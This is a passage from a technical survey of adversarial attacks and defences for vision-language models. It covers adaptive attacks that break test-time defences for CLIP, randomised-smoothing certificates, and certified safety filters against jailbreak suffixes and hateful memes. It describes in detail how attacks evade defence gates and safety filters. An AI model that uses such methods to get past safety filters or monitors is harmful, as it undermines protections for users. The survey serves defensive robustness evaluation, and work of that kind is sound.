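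A JPEG result is therefore reliable only to the extent that the attack accounts for the rounding. This applies to the figure of about 50% that Sun and colleagues reported for JPEG with a grammar checker.

### The re-evaluations of 2018, 2020 and 2022

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks reduced accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven and to about 55% for the other, under the threat models that the designers had chosen. One of the six used JPEG compression among other image transformations. The two defences that didn't rely on hidden gradients used adversarial training.

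Designers then began to run their own adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the designers of each had attempted such tests. No single attack would have been enough for all thirteen, so they had to work out which part of each defence made it resist attacks and choose a loss to suit that part.

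In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine defences that adjust the input or the model at the moment of use. The designers had claimed that each made its underlying model more robust, and most of those models already had adversarial training. Under suitable attacks, none of the defences was significantly more robust than its underlying model, and some were less robust. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that most of the published language-model defences they tested failed against adaptive attackers.

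### Four test-time defences for CLIP

Adversarial training of CLIP takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so researchers have kept looking for defences that don't change the weights. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, March 2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC). TTC adds weak random noise to an image and measures how far CLIP's embedding moves. The embeddings of images attacked with PGD tend to move unusually little, so if the movement is below a threshold, TTC runs a few PGD steps to push the embedding away from its current position. In the paper's tests, the attacker knows CLIP's weights and gradients but not what the user does to the image afterwards.

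*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) followed in November. It embeds one flipped and four rotated copies of the image and records how each embedding shifts from the original's. If the shifts point in nearly the same direction, which Su and Balogh treat as a sign of an attack, ATAC corrects the image's embedding by moving it along the average shift. In the main tests, the attacks again target CLIP alone, but in a separate set the attacker has full knowledge of ATAC.

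*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) reported that strong noise moves attacked images further than ordinary ones, the reverse of the pattern TTC relies on. Its drift gate adds strong noise to a copy of the image, measures the movement, and switches on another defence, such as TTC, only if the movement exceeds a threshold. In this setup, the attacker doesn't know that a defence is in use.

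The same assumption appears in *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, August 2026). ReACT-CLIP measures how far an image's embedding moves under weak and strong noise, and uses the relative increase to decide how much noise to add to ten copies of the image. If this increase and the instability of CLIP's prediction together exceed a threshold, it moves the image's embedding to the average of the ten copies' embeddings, then the same distance further in the same direction.

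The table gives average accuracy at a budget of 4/255, with PGD aimed at undefended CLIP.

| Defence | Datasets | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16 | 56.0% | 20.6% |
| ATAC | 13 | 60.2% | 80.9% |
| Drift gate with TTC | 8 | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 12 | 65.4% | 61.0% |

Without a defence, CLIP's accuracy under these attacks is between 0.01% and 0.11%. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the datasets differ and the drift-gating tests use a larger CLIP model. TTC does better against a smaller attack, raising accuracy at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%. The gate mostly helps with ordinary images. On the same eight datasets, TTC with its original trigger scored 61.7% without an attack and 69.7% under attack, so the gate recovered 11.5 points of accuracy on ordinary images with almost no loss of accuracy under attack.

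### Scores above the possible maximum

ATAC's true robust accuracy can't be 80.9%. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy without an attack, which is 60.2%. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, the attack helped the defence, raising ATAC's accuracy from 16.5% to 65.6%.

Su and Balogh noticed this and proposed an explanation. Untargeted PGD raises the loss on the correct label, so it pushes the embedding directly away from the correct caption. The perturbation therefore contains information about the correct label. A defence that can estimate the direction of the push and reverse it will move the embedding towards the right answer, even for a picture that CLIP would have misclassified without the attack.

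They tested the explanation on six datasets with attacks that carry either more or less information about the label. None of these attacks uses knowledge of ATAC.

| Attack on undefended CLIP | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 81.4% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong answer | 54.1% |
| PGD that pushes the embedding away from its original position, ignoring labels | 37.5% |
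| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 35.4% |

Changing the objective removed more than half of the measured robustness. This makes the original figure less reliable even as a measure of robustness to attackers who don't know about ATAC, since they could easily choose a wrong label to aim for. The increase at 127.5/255 fails another check from the section on attacks, because a larger budget can't make the best attack worse.

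Malik and colleagues call this effect label leakage in the ReACT-CLIP paper. They measure it for two earlier defences that, like ReACT-CLIP, move the embedding towards an average of noisy copies. CLIP's accuracy without an attack was 66.5%, but with strong enough correction the defended model reached 85.3% under attack at 16/255. When they applied the correction to misclassified images without attacking them first, almost none became correct. They therefore attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, and pass the others through the defence without attacking them.

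This rule removes the impossible scores, but the attack still pushes each image directly away from its true label, and the defence can still use that push. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy is 58.5% at 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255, 59.9% at 8/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. An attacker with a larger budget may submit the image made for the smallest, so ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy is at most 58.5% at all four budgets. Malik and colleagues explain that accuracy dips at 1/255 because weakly attacked images are hard to tell from ordinary ones, so some go uncorrected. An attacker could exploit this by changing each image no more than necessary, much as early stopping did against ATAC.

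ReACT-CLIP also kept 60.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255, on nine of the datasets. AutoAttack is a strong ensemble when aimed at the system under test, but here it was aimed at undefended CLIP. Its standard version runs its attacks in turn and stops attacking an image once one succeeds. The first attack, another untargeted form of PGD, fools undefended CLIP on nearly every image, so the later attacks probably added little.

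### Attacking TTC and ATAC directly

Su and Balogh also built two attacks with access to every part of ATAC, including its rotations, threshold and correction size. The threshold hides the gradient like JPEG's rounding does, because a small change to the image usually doesn't change whether ATAC corrects it. Each attack therefore adds a smooth term to its loss that pushes the image towards one side of the threshold.

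The "Avoid" attack raises the loss of ordinary CLIP while making the shifts of the flipped and rotated copies point in different directions, so that ATAC leaves the embedding unchanged. The "Lure" attack aligns the shifts to trigger the correction, and raises the loss of the whole system, including the correction. Both use EOT. For TTC, Su and Balogh ran an attack that Xing and colleagues had proposed, which reduces the effect of the counterattack, and added one of their own. They also label these two Lure and Avoid. The averages below cover six datasets at 4/255.

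| Defence | PGD on undefended CLIP | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | 79.7% | 24.6% | 7.7% |

(These are averages of the listed scores for each dataset. The averages printed in the paper differ from them by up to three points.)

ATAC loses nine tenths of its measured accuracy, and TTC loses more. Su and Balogh describe the 7.7% accuracy that ATAC retains as nontrivial robustness in worst-case conditions. This is well above undefended CLIP's result of about 0.1%, but it was measured under the stronger of two attacks, so the worst case may be lower. A targeted version of Avoid would be a natural next test. According to Su and Balogh, Avoid does poorly because raising the loss on the true label makes the shifts line up, and a targeted attack has less of this effect. They also count the time needed to attack ATAC as an advantage. The attacks took about 0.65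 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 seconds or less for TTC, but neither time would deter an attacker with a graphics processor.

Xing and colleagues had anticipated this result. They list adaptive attacks among TTC's limitations, citing the 2022 re-evaluation.

### Attackers who don't know the defence

The drift-gating paper says its attacks target the base CLIP model, in a scenario where "attackers rely on publicly available pretrained models and are unaware of the deployed defense". Under EOT-PGD, an attack that averages over randomness, the combined average of ordinary and attacked accuracy for the gate with TTC falls only from 71.4% to 70.4%. Such averaging makes an attack adaptive only if the random steps belong to the defence, and the stated protocol aims attacks at CLIP before any defence is applied. The main results include no attack aimed at the gate.

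There are reasons to assume that an attacker doesn't know the defence. CLIP's weights are public, but a company's image-processing steps usually aren't, so someone who downloads CLIP and builds an attack image at home may not know that the service adds noise and checks the embedding. Attack images already in circulation weren't designed for a defence that the company installs later. A filter that takes little compute and stops most of these attacks is worth having even if an expert could get past it, and a shared protocol lets researchers compare filters. *ReACT-CLIP* adds that its defender doesn't know the attacker's budget either.

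Testing with uninformed attacks is closer to the max-min problem, where the attacker commits first, so the result sets no upper limit on the damage an informed attacker could do. Even as a measure of uninformed attacks, the test is incomplete if the tester tries only one kind, as ATAC's fall from 81.4% to 35.4% shows.

*Beyond False Stability* also defends the assumption on the grounds that the gate uses noise only to detect attacks, while the defences behind it work on the original image. But an attacker could still know about the gate. An informed attacker could penalise movement under strong noise to try to keep the image below the threshold. If that worked, the system would run ordinary CLIP, which scored 0.01% under attack. Only testing can show whether an image can both fool CLIP and pass the gate within a budget of 4/255. ATAC's results suggest that evading a gate makes an attack weaker,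 because Avoid did less damage than Lure.

A defender who relies on attackers not knowing the defence would need evidence about the deployment as well as the model, starting with evidence that the defence is hard to guess. The ReACT-CLIP code is public and its settings are the same for every dataset, so an attacker who suspects its use can practise on a local copy. An attacker could also optimise an attack against several published defences at once, without having to guess which one is in use. Testers could measure this risk with little effort by running images built for one defence, such as ATAC, against the others.

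Defenders also need to know how quickly attackers can learn the secret. Attackers who can submit images and see the model's answers learn something from each failed attempt. A useful test would therefore give attackers no description of the defence, limit their queries, and measure the model's accuracy as that limit is raised. Records of real attacks would also help if they showed that most attackers reuse images made on public models. Malik and colleagues' LLaVA experiments were a partial step towards such testing, as they included an attacker who expected random noise.

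Reporting results both with and without adaptive attacks would show how much a defence depends on secrecy. On the six datasets with adaptive tests, ATAC's result falls from 79.7% to 7.7% when the attacker knows how it works, so it loses nearly all of its measured protection.

### When to stop looking for a better attack

Even many failed attacks don't prove that no attack can succeed. The thirteen defences of 2020 had already survived adaptive attacks by their own designers, who may have stopped too early. An adaptive test can still make a claim refutable. Suppose a designer publishes the code and claims that no attack within 4/255 will bring accuracy below 50% on a named set of images, even if the attacker knows everything except the random draws. One such attack that lowers accuracy to 40% disproves the claim, and anyone can check the result. A claim that covers only uninformed attackers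 is harder to refute, because the designer can reply that the successful attacker knew too much.

Testers can reasonably stop when further effort no longer changes the result. Accuracy should stay about the same with more PGD steps, restarts or random draws in the average, and with a different objective, including a targeted one. The attack should also pass the budget checks described earlier. For a defence with a gate, testers can also attack the system with the gate forced open and with it forced shut. If both versions fail easily but the complete system resists, the gate's hidden gradient is probably hindering the attack, and testers should address that before crediting the defence.

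Someone other than the designer should also attack the defence, with enough computing time to make the test meaningful. The test report should state how many steps, restarts and random draws the attacker used, so that the next tester knows where to begin. Researchers run adaptive attacks even on models with certificates, to check that the code matches the proof.

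## Certificates from random noise

A lower bound on true robust accuracy requires a proof. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, is the proof method that scales best to large networks. It uses only a network's outputs, not its weights, so it applies to CLIP or LLaVA in the same way as to a small classifier.

### Building the smoothed model

Any classifier f can serve as the base model. To answer a query about an image x, the smoothed model g makes many copies of x, adds fresh random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the category that f picks most often:

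$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η adds to each colour value a separate draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 moves about a third of the values by more than a quarter of the scale.

An attacker may still be able to fool f on a single image, but the vote depends on the whole cloud of noisy copies around x. A small change to x moves this cloud only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one and the vote shares can't change much.

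Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, restate the procedure that turns a vote into a certificate:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies and note which category gets the most votes.
2. Run f on a new, much larger batch (100,000 copies in their experiments) and count the votes for that category.
3. Convert the count into p, a lower bound on the category's true vote share, with a standard binomial method. The bound is wrong with a probability of at most α.
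4. If p is above 1/2, return the category and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) gives the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of the curve lies below z = 2.33.

### Where the radius comes from

Suppose we know only that the base model f answers "dog" on a share p of the noisy copies of x. Many models fit this description. If an attacker then moves the image by a change δ of length r, the proof has to cover the model whose share of "dog" answers falls the most.

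Finding it is like a packing problem. The "dog" region must contain a share p of the cloud before the attack, but as little of the cloud as possible after it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 for statistical tests. Their lemma tells us to fill the region with the points that have the lowest likelihood ratio, which is the density of the cloud after the attack divided by its density before, and to stop when the region holds p. For Gaussian noise the ratio at a point z is

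$$\gamma(z)=\exp\!\left(\frac{r\,u-r^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where u is the distance of z from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio rises steadily with u, so the worst "dog" region is everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. To hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by r, which leaves a share of

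$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right)$$

"Dog" keeps its majority until the centre of the noise crosses the boundary, which cannot happen while r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base model with the same p gives "dog" at least as many votes.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Under an attack of length 0.3, the winning class would keep at least 87% of the votes. If there are more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Testers usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives the two-class formula again.

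### What the radius is worth in pixels

The radius is an ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 0.58 covers an attacker who changes a single colour value by up to 0.58 of the brightness scale. But a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changes all of them equally can move each by only 0.58/√150,528, or about 0.0015. The certificate therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.38/255, roughly a tenth of the common test budget of 4/255.

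A change of 4/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of 6.1. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise, so p falls. The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree and α is 0.001, then p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. To certify a radius of 6.1, a tester would need σ = 1.6, which is more than the whole brightness scale, and a base model that still recognised every copy.

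The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so an operator who certifies smoothed CLIP and then deploys ordinary CLIP has no guarantee. The certificate also holds only with the stated confidence. At α = 0.001, a tester who certifies 1,000 images should expect up to one invalid certificate. The certificate guarantees that the model's answer is stable, but that answer may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only certified images that the model classifies correctly.

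### CLIP with captions written by the user

Each new set of captions turns CLIP into a new classifier that needs new certificates. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, processing 100,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet picture takes CLIP about 67 seconds. Nirala and colleagues look for ways to reuse this computation. In their threat model, the attacker may change the image within an ℓ2 radius but not the captions, and the certificate covers the smoothed model's choice among those captions.

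Their most useful method works because an image's embedding doesn't depend on the captions. The tester stores the embeddings of all the noisy copies once, then compares them with the embeddings of each new set of captions. This takes 1.44 seconds per image and gives the same radius as recomputing them, but the stored embeddings take up hundreds of megabytes per image and noise level.

The incremental method transfers a certificate from one set of captions to another. The tester runs the new set on only 10,000 copies and finds the known set whose answers agree with it most often. If the two sets disagree on at most a share ζ of the copies, their vote shares differ by at most ζ, so the new radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ). With p = 0.99 and ζ = 0.01, the certified radius falls from 0.58 to 0.51. If the two sets disagree on more than 1% of the sample, the tester certifies the new set from scratch.

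The speed gain was modest. For the ResNet-50 model on ImageNet, certification was 1.32 times as fast as usual at σ = 0.25 and slightly slower at σ = 1. Even captions with almost identical embeddings often had very different vote shares. The printed algorithm also uses the same 10,000 copies to choose the closest of 70 known sets and to bound the disagreement. The chosen set will tend to look closer than it is, so the stated confidence needs a correction.

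A third method replaces the stored embeddings with a bell curve fitted to them. It is 137 times as fast as the standard method, but it sometimes overestimated the radius. In tests by Nirala and colleagues, lowering p by 1% almost always prevented this. They present the result as a heuristic, not a proof.

They also measure radii after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides brightness differences by about 0.27, so their scale differs from the one in the example above. A radius of 0.58 on their scale is only about 0.15 on the original one, or 0.1/255 per value if the attacker changes all values equally. They acknowledge that CLIP's robustness in the original image space is "quite limited".

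### Written answers

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so no single wording is likely to win a majority vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a judge, usually another language model, that sorts the answers into classes so that votes can be counted by class. The judge can label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to a command from a robot's fixed list, or group answers that mean the same thing.

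The noise applies only to the image and the prompt stays fixed, so the certificate does not cover changes to the text. It guarantees which class wins the vote, but not the wording of the response. For example, if a model refuses a harmful request, the certificate can show that the "harmless" class will still win after any image change within the radius.

Judges make mistakes, and the proof handles them by assumption. Suppose a judge mislabels a share e of the answers in each class. If p is the true share of harmless answers, the judge will report a share of

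$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the true share is 0.944. Such errors make the model look less consistent than it is. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the radius computed from q is safe whenever the judge is wrong less than half the time.

This conclusion fails if the judge's errors are lopsided. If only 45% of the answers are harmless, a judge that misses 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one will label 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 56% of them harmless. The procedure can then certify "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful. The certificate remains valid for the judge's verdict, but not for whether the answers are actually harmless. The first formula also needs the exact value of e, and a tester who substitutes an upper limit on the judge's error rate will overestimate p.

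In the experiments, LLaVA 1.6 answered harmful prompts paired with an image, and Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, judged its answers. The noise level was 0.5. One of the four prompts shown in detail got no certificate because LLaVA mostly gave harmful answers.

Seferis and colleagues also tested how many copies are necessary. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and about half the radius with 10,000. Most of this loss comes from the confidence bound. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the largest possible radius at α = 0.001 is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.2σ with 10,000. They call the loss minimal in their abstract, which understates a reduction of about half. But using fewer copies saves a lot of time. On four A100 graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38, while a single answer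 took about 1.6.

### Smoothing the encoder's output

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, avoid the judge by certifying the vision encoder's output instead of the final answer. Their smoothed encoder averages the embeddings of many noisy copies. The attacker may again change only the image, within an ℓ2 radius ε, and the certificate is a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the smoothed embedding of the altered image and the ordinary embedding of the original:

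$$\cos\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

S measures how little random noise changes the encoder's embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An average similarity of 0.8 gives an S of 0.9. With σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.25 then can't push the similarity below 0.57.

Ordinary encoders tolerate noise poorly, so Xia and colleagues add a small denoising network before the encoder and a correction network after it. At σ = 0.5, this increased the average radius within which the similarity stays at 0.5 or higher. The radius rose from 0.101 to 0.455 for CLIP and from 0.134 to 0.514 for SigLIP 2, a similar encoder.

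A similarity of 0.5 doesn't settle what the complete system will answer. For retrieval, Xia and colleagues work out the similarity that is needed. If the image scores a_y with its best caption and a_k with a rival, and the two captions have a similarity of ρ with each other, the best caption stays ahead when the image embedding keeps a similarity of more than

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

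Scores of 0.30 and 0.25 with ρ = 0.8 are ordinary for CLIP and give a threshold of 0.997. An embedding could therefore pass the 0.5 test easily and still match the wrong caption.

There is no such threshold for generated text. Extending the guarantee to predictions requires an output stage simple enough to solve exactly, such as a linear layer or a comparison of cosine similarities. A language model that takes image features and generates a sentence is too complex for this, and a small change in the features may change a word. The proof covers only the encoder's output, so the results for multimodal language models in the same work measure performance under attack and do not certify the models' answers.

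### Voting on random parts of both inputs

Unlike the certificates above, MMCert (Wang, Fu and others, 2024) covers an attacker who changes image and text together. It deletes information instead of adding noise. It splits each modality into basic elements, such as words or image patches, keeps a random selection from each, and takes a vote over many such selections. The certificate applies to the category that wins the vote, and it allows the attacker to add, delete or modify a limited number of elements in each modality, by any amount.

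The method works because most selections miss the few elements the attacker altered. Suppose each selection keeps 5 of 100 image patches and 2 of 20 words, and the attacker alters 2 patches and 1 word. A selection misses both patches about 90% of the time and the word 90% of the time, so it misses all three about 81% of the time. The attacker can therefore influence at most 19% of the votes, and a category with 70% of the votes will keep at least 51%, which is still a majority.

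This budget limits the number of altered patches but not how much each one changes. An attacker who makes a small change to every pixel alters all the patches, so the certificate doesn't cover the kind of image attack used in most of the earlier experiments.

### One budget for words and pixels

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness to attacks that combine small changes to all pixels with changes to a few words. An attacker with budget (d, ε) may change up to d text tokens, for example by appending them to the prompt, and move the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise to the image and gives each exposed token a probability β of being replaced by a random one.

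Separate certificates for the text and the image, each computed with the other input held fixed, cannot simply be combined into a joint certificate. The linear example at the start, where a joint attack succeeded although neither part did alone, suggests why. For smoothed models, the reason follows from the Neyman-Pearson argument. Whether a noisy text-image pair falls in the worst base model's worst region depends on the product of its text and image likelihood ratios, so a pair with a low text ratio may stay in that region even if its image ratio is fairly high.

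In an invented example, the noisy text can only be a or b. The smoothed model labels 90% of the noisy image-text pairs "unsafe", and the majority label is its output. The attacker changes the prompt, which shifts the probabilities of a and b, and moves the image by a distance of 1.2σ.

| Noisy text | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Worst model says "unsafe" up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
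| a | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.66σ |
| b | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.51σ |

The last column gives the boundary's position along the direction of the image attack. This position differs between the rows, which no pair of separate thresholds could reproduce. At least 75% of the votes remain "unsafe" if only the text changes, and at least 53% if only the image changes. Both separate certificates therefore succeed, but the joint attack can reduce the share to 46%, which flips the decision.

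### The hybrid theorem

The main theorem of Delattre and colleagues gives the general recipe. Write t for the original text, t′ for the attacker's text, z for a noisy text, and γ₁(z) for the probability of z given t′ divided by its probability given t. For an image change of length r, first find the threshold κ that makes the worst region hold the known vote share p:

$$\sum_z P(z\mid t)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma(\log\kappa-\log\gamma_1(z))}{r}\right)=p$$

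Then calculate how much of that region remains after the attack:

$$V(t';r)=\sum_z P(z\mid t')\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma(\log\kappa-\log\gamma_1(z))}{r}-\frac r\sigma\right)$$

In the example, each sum has two terms, and the bracket in the first equation is the boundary position in the table's last column, measured in units of σ. Delattre and colleagues prove that V never rises as r increases, so checking the full image budget, r = ε, is enough. The lowest V over all allowed texts t′ is the guaranteed vote share. If this share is above the decision threshold, the input is certified for the whole joint budget.

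The image noise makes the calculation easier. Noisy text alone takes discrete values with fixed probabilities, so filling the worst region to exactly p may require only part of one value (half of b, in the text-only case above). Gaussian image noise spreads the combined ratio over a continuous range, so exactly one κ fits, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the search interval.

Random replacement treats all tokens alike, so the ratios depend only on how many tokens the attacker changed, not which ones. One representative text therefore covers every attack that changes the same number of tokens, which avoids an infeasible search over all possible texts. This calculation takes less than a second. The model calls take far longer, about 500 seconds per input for 10,000 noisy pairs at a range of text budgets, compared with 156 seconds for smoothing the image alone.

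When the attacker leaves the text alone, the theorem reduces to the Gaussian certificate, and as σ grows without limit, it reduces to the text-only one. Delattre and colleagues tested the theorem on census records, which mix numbers with categories. With a linear classifier and fixed categories, over 30% of records were certified at radii up to 1.9. When the attacker could change two categories, no records were certified beyond a radius of 0.75.

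### Memes that are unsafe only in combination

The main test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels an image and its text as safe or unsafe. Delattre and colleagues took pictures and captions from the Hateful Memes dataset, removed the writing from the pictures, and kept 400 cases in which the model called the picture and the caption safe separately but unsafe together. The attacker tries to get the pair labelled safe, and a certificate guarantees that the smoothed filter will still flag it.

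They report average radii for 100 cases in which at least one method gave a certificate:

| Method | Image radius (ℓ2) | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text smoothing only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid (image radius at one token) | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint guarantee therefore reduces each budget only slightly at this level, but the selection of cases raises the averages. At an image radius of 0.5 with three appended tokens, 38% of the examples had a certificate with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. With five or more tokens, almost none did.

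With a higher β, certificates cover longer suffixes but fewer examples have one. At β = 0.1, 82% of examples had a certificate, for 2.3 tokens on average. At β = 1, where random tokens replace the whole suffix, 41% had one, for 8 tokens on average. All four percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/17, which suggests a very small sample.

Certificates were much weaker when the attacker could replace any word in the caption instead of adding words at the end. The average budget fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text smoothing alone. Replacing a word can change the meaning of a meme, as when "love" becomes "hate" in "Look how many people love you", so the label should be allowed to change too. Smoothing the whole caption also lowered accuracy without an attack, to about 33% at β = 0.25, compared with over 90% when only the suffix received noise.

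On MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection of 1,680 safety tests, only 7.5% of cases depended on the combination in this way. For those cases, the average certificate covered 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37, without further tuning.

### A very low threshold

These radii depend heavily on the decision rule. The smoothed filter flags an input when more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, or about one in 22,000, instead of requiring a majority. For image changes alone, the radius becomes

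$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where τ is the threshold. At this value of τ, Φ⁻¹(τ) is −3.91. With σ = 1, an input that looks unsafe in only half of its noisy copies gets a radius of 3.91, almost the average in the table. A majority rule would give it no radius at all. (The table's averages fit σ = 1, because 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 can't certify more than about 3.6.)

Delattre and colleagues describe the threshold as very conservative. The filter is conservative, since it flags an input when even a tiny share of the votes are unsafe, but the low threshold also makes "unsafe" certificates easier to obtain. It probably causes false alarms too, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for harmless pairs. Clearing an input is also slow. To conclude with 99% confidence that the share of unsafe votes is below the threshold, an operator needs about 100,000 noisy copies with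 no unsafe votes, which would take about 26 minutes at the speed measured for image smoothing.

### Attacks on the certified filter

To see how tight the certificates are, Delattre and colleagues attacked the smoothed filter. Their attack alternates between changing the appended tokens and taking PGD steps on the image, and at each stage it estimates the share of "safe" votes from 1,000 noisy copies. They ran it for 20 rounds on 20 examples, both within and beyond the certified budget.

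| Attack budget | "Safe" result |
|---|---|
| Certified budget | 74.3% |
| 1.5 times the image radius | 75.3% |
| 3 times the image radius | 76.6% |
| 2 extra tokens | 76.4% |
| 4 extra tokens | 90.2% |

The paper defines the last column as the share of trials in which the attack crossed the decision threshold. By that definition, three quarters of the attacks inside the certified budget would have succeeded, which would refute the certificate. The discussion treats the numbers as the average share of "safe" votes, which is the only reading consistent with its conclusion that no attack succeeded.

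On this reading, about 26% of the votes are still "unsafe" at the certified budget, which is thousands of times the threshold. The attack never came close to the limit, even with budgets well beyond the certified one. This may be because the certificates are loose or because the attack is weak. Tripling the image radius changed the result by less than its margin of error, which suggests that a weak image search is at least part of the reason. The result also depends heavily on the threshold, since a majority rule would have passed a typical attacked meme as safe.

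### Why random deletion fails on the memes

Delattre and colleagues also tested an MMCert-style baseline on about 100 of the memes. The average share of "unsafe" votes fell from 100% to 12% when the baseline kept half of the words and image patches, and to 1.8% when it kept 5%. No meme got a certificate at any setting that deleted words or patches.

A hateful combination of text and image may depend on one word and one part of the image. If deletion keeps each with a probability of one half, it keeps both only a quarter of the time, and the chance falls further if more parts matter. Keeping the whole image and 20% of the text didn't help, nor did the reverse. Deletion suits tasks in which many parts of the input carry the same evidence.

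The comparison isn't quite equal, because the baseline's average of 12% is far above the hybrid method's threshold of 0.0046%. The baseline must have had a much higher threshold, presumably a majority. But the lower threshold wouldn't have helped certify a typical meme. If one word changes, a method that keeps half the words will include the changed word in half of its selections, and the attacker may control all of those votes. The "unsafe" share would have to exceed 50% to guarantee that any "unsafe" votes survive the attack. At all four settings, the average "unsafe" share was smaller than the proportion of the input kept.

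### Certificates that rest on an assumption about attacks

The proofs so far limit the size of the attacker's change but assume nothing about how the attacker finds it. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence for text-only language models, has a different kind of certificate. It protects against jailbreak suffixes, which are strings of characters that an attacker appends to a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a vote on whether the replies comply.

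The original certificate assumes that a suffix always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with suffixes from two known attacks. Success rates fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but they didn't reach zero. Two of the curves fitted to Llama 2 level off at 1.3% and 4.3%, so no value of k satisfies the assumption on these curves.

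Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that a suffix with at least k changed characters works with a probability of at most e. Each copy then blocks the attack with a probability of at least

$$(1-e)\times P(\text{at least } k \text{ changes fall in the suffix})$$

and the binomial distribution gives the probability that the vote blocks it. In their worked case, an organisation wants to stop 95% of attacks. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 per copy. The fitted curve gives a success rate below 5% at k = 6. About 98% of copies have at least six changes in the suffix, so each copy blocks the attack with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. With ten copies, the vote blocks it more than 99.9% of the time.

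The calculation is correct if e is 5%, but that figure describes existing attacks. The paper's threat model excludes an attacker who adapts the suffix to the random changes within a query, though the paper concedes that adaptive attacks on a substitute model are possible in theory. If someone found a suffix that survived 60% of the changes, the same formula would guarantee the defence a success rate of only about 34%.

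Even for existing attacks, the fitted curve doesn't establish the assumption, because it averages over many suffixes and the assumption has to hold for each one. If 5% of suffixes survived every change and the rest survived none, the average success rate would be 5%, but the vote would fail every time against those 5%.

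## Certificates from bounds computed through the network

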